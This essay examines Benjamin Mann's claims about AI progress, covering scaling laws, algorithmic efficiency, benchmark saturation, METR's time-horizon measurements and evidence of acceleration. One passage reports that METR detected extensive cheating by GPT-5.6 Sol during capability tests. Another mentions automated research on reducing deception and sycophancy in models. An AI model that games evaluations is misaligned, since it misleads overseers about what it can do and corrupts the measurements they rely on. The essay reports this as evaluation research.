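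Mann did not mention that a company might choose to wait. Anthropic has delayed pre-training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees to alignment projects. A six-week delay hardly changes a 2028 estimate, but a long delay across the industry would change it.

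### Methods keep improving

Mann lists compute, algorithms and data as the ingredients of scaling laws. His example of a better algorithm is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM (long short-term memory). He said that transformers have the higher exponent, so their loss falls faster as compute grows. A small difference in exponent matters more as compute increases. For example, if the exponents were 0.04 and 0.05, ten times the compute would cut the loss by 9 and 11 percent respectively, and a million times the compute would cut it by 42 and 50 percent.

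Better methods of this kind are worth more to developers who have more compute. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a technique that has the same effect as multiplying compute by 1.1 in one training run and by four in a run 100,000 times larger. If compute grew more slowly, the gains from such techniques would slow too. Davidson thinks this would only slightly slow the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, given how companies probably measure their algorithmic progress.

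Mann said that the cost of a given amount of intelligence had fallen tenfold, and that if this continued, three years would bring "1000x smarter models for the same price". He evidently meant tenfold a year, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Three tenfold falls give the same capability at a thousandth of the cost, so a developer who keeps spending the same amount has, in effect, a thousand times the compute. Under the power law, 1,000^(−0.05) is about 0.71, so the loss falls by 29 percent, for example from 3.0 to 2.12. At a loss of 3.0, the model's uncertainty about the next word is equivalent to a choice among about 20 equally likely words, and at 2.12 to a choice among about 8. That could make a great difference in practice, but the law doesn't imply a thousandfold gain in intelligence.

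*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, or 216-fold over three years. Mann's figure also covers data and the efficiency of running models on chips, so the two could both be right. The difference between the two figures matters a lot for costs but much less for capability, since 216 times the effective compute still cuts the loss by 24 percent.

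A smaller experiment suggests much slower gains. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of the public training methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together they made it about 44 times as efficient over six years, which is less than a twofold gain per year. The runs used at most 10^19 operations, so they would not show any gain that appears only at larger scale. Patel and Han argue that new model designs mattered mainly because they made larger runs possible.

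If most of the progress came from data, however, it could stall when developers run out of new text to collect and filter. AI-generated data might fill the gap, and Patel and Han have no particular reason to think it won't, but they did not test this. A possible data shortage is a more serious objection to Mann's premise than uncertainty about the exact yearly rate, because he names data as an ingredient of progress without asking how much is left.

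Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, holds in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in capability. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the largest models may well have used more.

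Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, which fits Mann's answer that compute is the main bottleneck, although the rest of Kaplan's account seems to conflict with it. 机器之心 explains that developers need huge amounts of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Even if the final training run is modest, developers need a lot of compute to find the methods that make it so.

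### Models can improve themselves if they can run experiments

Anthropic trains Claude partly on feedback from AI. The model criticises its own answer using written principles, rewrites it, and then learns to give the better answer straight away. Mann raises the main objection to this kind of self-improvement. Many people expect it to stall, he said, because a model can't correct mistakes it can't see. He replies that scientists face the same problem and solve it by experiment, and that models with the same tools could become much better than humans by "banging their head against reality".

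Unlike self-criticism, experiments provide evidence of error from outside the model. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026), AI agents at Anthropic tried to reduce ten failures in small open models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They succeeded, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Each failure was measurable, so the agents could check whether an idea had worked.

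*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests a skill that is harder to score, choosing the better of two safety research proposals. Over 92 pairs, the best model matched the experts' labels 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for humans and 50 percent for guessing. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten points, so the best model may have done little better than guessing. Sarah Wang reran the test in November with newer models, and two scored near chance and one scored below it.

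Both results fit Mann's condition that models need to be able to experiment. When experiments take little compute, poor judgement does little harm, because agents can try hundreds of ideas and keep the ones that work. A large training run takes too much compute for that, so somebody has to pick good ideas beforehand. Much AI research produces a number, such as the loss, and this supports Mann's view. But the agents in the first study were given a list of known problems, and AI that runs its own research would also have to decide which problems are worth the compute.

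It is hard to tell how much AI already contributes to AI progress. Tadepalli reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's research has accelerated over the past year and that AI accounts for 80 percent of the acceleration. He argues that the share is below half, because a company has good reason to give more productive researchers more compute for experiments, and that compute accounts for part of the acceleration. In the model he uses, ten times the labour makes progress 3.5 times as fast, while ten times both the labour and the compute makes it ten times as fast. Outsiders can't determine AI's share because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

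AI's contribution to AI research may also be recent. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the sharp improvement in Anthropic's April 2026 model, Claude Mythos Preview, quotes the company as confident that the gains it could identify came from human research, without significant help from the AI models of the time.

Mann told Rachitsky that "probably we'll hit a wall at some point," and gave semiconductors as an example. His brother, who works in that industry, had told him that transistors can't shrink any further because each tiny fin of silicon would contain either one atom of the added element or none. But engineers have so far found ways around such limits. Mann gave no date for a wall in AI, and his estimate holds as long as it comes after about 2028.

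## Whether AI progress is slowing

On Lenny's Podcast, Rachitsky told Mann that many people felt AI was reaching a plateau because new models no longer seemed much smarter than the ones they replaced. In *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann*, Mann answered that this story comes out every six months or so and has "never been true", and that progress was speeding up. The claim that progress is speeding up needs its own evidence, because progress that isn't slowing could simply be steady.

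### The case for a slowdown in 2025

The people Mann was answering had some good reasons to think progress was slowing. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early believer in scaling, told Reuters in November 2024 that the gains from scaling up pre-training had levelled off. In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model until then, and charged developers 30 times as much for input text as it did for GPT-4o. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had argued since 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall, called it a "nothing burger". Within two months OpenAI said it would withdraw the model from developers. In May, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had delayed its own largest model, Llama 4 Behemoth, because engineers were struggling to improve it enough.

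The strongest argument for a slowdown was that making models bigger no longer brought worthwhile gains, and that the remaining gains came from reinforcement learning, which works best where a computer can check the answer. The flat pre-training loss of Anthropic's Sonnet models is consistent with part of this argument, but those models kept improving on broader tests, so AI as a whole had not stalled.

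Mann was about right on how often people argue that AI progress is slowing. The argument returned less than three weeks after his interview, when OpenAI released GPT-5. In October, *Is AI Slowing Down?* (Labenz and Torenberg, 2025) still discussed whether progress had slowed or people had just got used to breakthroughs.

Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) shows that AI progress can disappoint a careful observer without slowing down. Greenblatt had thought that by August AI might complete eight-hour programming tasks half the time, but GPT-5 reached that success rate only on tasks of a little over two hours. Yet by the same measure, he found that progress in 2025 was around 50 percent faster than the historical rate.

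### Frequent releases

Mann's main explanation for the apparent slowdown is that companies used to release a model about once a year and now release one every one to three months, so people compare each model with a very recent one. This comparison conflates how often models are released, how much each one improves, and how much AI improves in a year.

If the length of task that AI can complete grows eightfold a year, a company that releases one model a year goes from 30-minute tasks to 4-hour tasks in a single step. A company that releases a model every two months gets there in six steps, reaching 42 minutes, 1 hour, 85 minutes, 2 hours, 2 hours 50 minutes and then 4 hours. Each of its models handles tasks only 41 percent longer than the last, which many users would barely notice, even though the yearly gain is the same.

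Frequent releases therefore explain well why steady progress might feel slow. But Mann also offered them as evidence of acceleration, and to support that claim he would have needed to show that the gain per release had shrunk by a smaller factor than the number of releases had grown. If each of six releases a year brought a full doubling, progress would be twice as fast as in the example.

He also borrowed a comparison from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who likened working on AI to travelling near the speed of light, with five days passing on Earth for each day on board. The comparison fits badly here because such a traveller would come home to find that more had happened than expected, so progress would seem faster.

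### Benchmark saturation

Mann conceded that AI has stopped improving on some tasks, such as extracting information from a simple form, because it already does them perfectly. A similar problem affects benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. When scores approach the maximum (saturation), the test no longer distinguishes a good model from a much better one.

Researchers often model the chance that an AI answers a question correctly as

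chance = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50 percent. Raising ability by 2 brings it to 88 percent, by another 2 to 98.2 percent, and by another 2 to 99.8 percent. These equal improvements in ability add 38, 10 and less than 2 points to the score, so someone watching only the score would think progress had almost stopped.

Mann cited an Our World in Data chart as showing that models saturate a new benchmark within six to 12 months. He probably meant its chart of AI test scores relative to human performance. On that chart, AI took many years to match people at recognising handwriting and speech, but only about a year on GLUE, a 2018 test of language understanding. This supports a shrinking interval more than a fixed one of six to 12 months. The chart also shows when AI matched people, which is a different milestone from saturating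 a benchmark.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from experts in many fields, has lasted longer than Mann's range. The best model scored 8 percent in the paper that introduced it in January 2025 (Phan and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*). Anthropic reported 74.2 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. The newer model had tools, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the gain is large, and after 22 months scores can still rise.

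A saturated test can hide a lot of progress, as it has in mathematics. By the end of 2025 the best models scored at or near 100 percent on the AIME, a demanding American school competition that developers use as a benchmark, so their scores had almost no room left to reflect later advances. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). On 23 November, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Anthropic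 and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s.

### Why an exponential has no knee

Mann's other explanation is that people are bad at modelling exponential growth. He described a curve that looks flat until you "hit the knee of the curve" and it goes vertical. Psychologists have good evidence that people misjudge exponential growth. Wagenaar and Sagaria showed in 1975 that people badly underestimate where an exponential series will go, even when they can see its first few values.

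The knee in an exponential curve, however, depends on how the chart is drawn. If a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year, it reaches 1,024 at the end of a ten-year chart, and the line seems to bend around year 7, at an eighth of the chart's height. On a twenty-year chart, the quantity reaches about a million, and the line looks flat at year 7 and seems to bend around year 17. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling takes up the same height, the line is straight. Mann came close to this point later in the interview, when he said that AI was still on the flat-looking part of the curve compared with where it would be.

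Poor intuition about exponentials explains why people dismiss forecasts like 2028, but not why they think progress has slowed. Someone who expects next year's gain to equal last year's should keep being surprised by how much AI improves.

### METR's time horizons

Mann recommended a study by METR that measures AI by the length of task it can complete. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method because AI agents seemed to struggle more with stringing many steps together than with any single step. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, an AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its success rate, which can be written as

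success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the agent has a 50 percent chance of success. If h is two hours and b is 1, the agent succeeds on 80 percent of half-hour tasks, 50 percent of two-hour tasks and 20 percent of eight-hour tasks. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are rather than how long the agent works, since the agent usually finishes several times faster than a person.

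Mann used the study for product planning, advising people to build for six months or a year ahead because things that work 20 percent of the time "will start working 100% of the time". On the curve above, raising the success rate on an eight-hour task from 20 to 80 percent takes a horizon 16 times as long, or four doublings. At METR's original estimate of seven months per doubling, that takes more than two years. Mann's timeline would require a faster trend than that estimate, and METR has since found that the trend is faster.

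In January 2026 METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and measured many models again:

| Model | Release | Time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
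| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |

The horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. At the most recent rate, it doubles about four times a year. Some of the apparent speed comes from the choice of tasks, since the old set gave doubling times of 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024, but both sets show faster growth in recent years. GPT-5 disappointed people that summer, but it was almost exactly on trend. Its horizon was 77 percent longer than that of o3, which came out less than four months earlier. This is equivalent to doubling about every 137 days.

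METR's measurements became much less certain in 2026, as models began to complete nearly every task in the set. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. Understanding AI notes that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. In March METR corrected a statistical mistake, which cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent. By May it was warning that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. The new set of tasks had lasted a little over three months, shorter than Mann's range for saturation.

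When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. R&D World reports that the model's estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR discards those attempts and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis allowing for errors in the human times. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but doubling times moved by less than 10 percent in every version. This is expected, because multiplying every horizon by the same number leaves the doubling time unchanged. One untested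 possibility is that METR used stronger people on the harder tasks, which could make the trend itself wrong.

A doubling of the time horizon may also represent different amounts of progress at different task lengths. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models covered most of that easier range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Correcting for this makes the progress in 2023 and 2024 less impressive, but not the progress since then.

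In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. METR added far longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review.

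### Evidence of acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is the best direct test of Mann's stronger claim. It examines four measures: METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics tests, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale so that progress can still be measured after any one of them is saturated. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data for each measure, checked how well each curve predicted the following months, then added more data and repeated the test. Epoch AI also filled in the days between releases so that more frequent releases alone would not look like faster progress.

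Progress accelerated on three of the four measures. Two straight lines fit the data best, one for older models and another, two to three times as steep, for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models first appeared in 2024, so Mann was right in July 2025 that progress had sped up, although his argument from release schedules didn't show it. The two lines suggest that progress sped up once and then continued at a steady pace, but Epoch AI could not rule out curves that keep getting steeper.

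The pace may have changed again since then. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, discusses METR's estimate that Anthropic's capabilities are now advancing about twice as fast (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop in AI 2027.) Mowshowitz grants that the public models alone could reflect a single jump at Claude Mythos, with the same pace before and after. The case for a lasting acceleration depends on models that Anthropic has not released.

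### Slower progress on messy work

Of Epoch AI's four measures, only WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. Epoch AI warns that the other three measures lean heavily towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and that progress elsewhere may not have sped up in the same way.

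In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) makes the best current case that the famous time-horizon curves are misleading. He compares horizons estimated from benchmarks with figures OpenAI and Google have published about AI's work inside their own companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark-based horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models, and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models of 1 September, the benchmarks imply a horizon of almost 27 hours, while OpenAI's internal estimate is about 12 minutes.

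A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If both horizons doubled every 131 days, real work would trail the benchmarks by a little under two years. That lag would delay Mann's date, but it wouldn't show that progress is slowing. Naam also finds, however, that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts. If that trend is real, the delay is getting longer, but the finding rests on only four months of data from one company. The 80 percent threshold is also hard to meet in real work because some requests are impossible. If a quarter of them require information that nobody has, even a perfect worker can't succeed 80 percent of the time.

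Judgement is harder still to measure. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. These tests are too new to show a trend, so AI's judgement could be improving slowly, or quickly from a low level. Mann's "never been true" is well supported for work that a computer can check, but the record is too short to tell whether it holds for work that depends on judgement.
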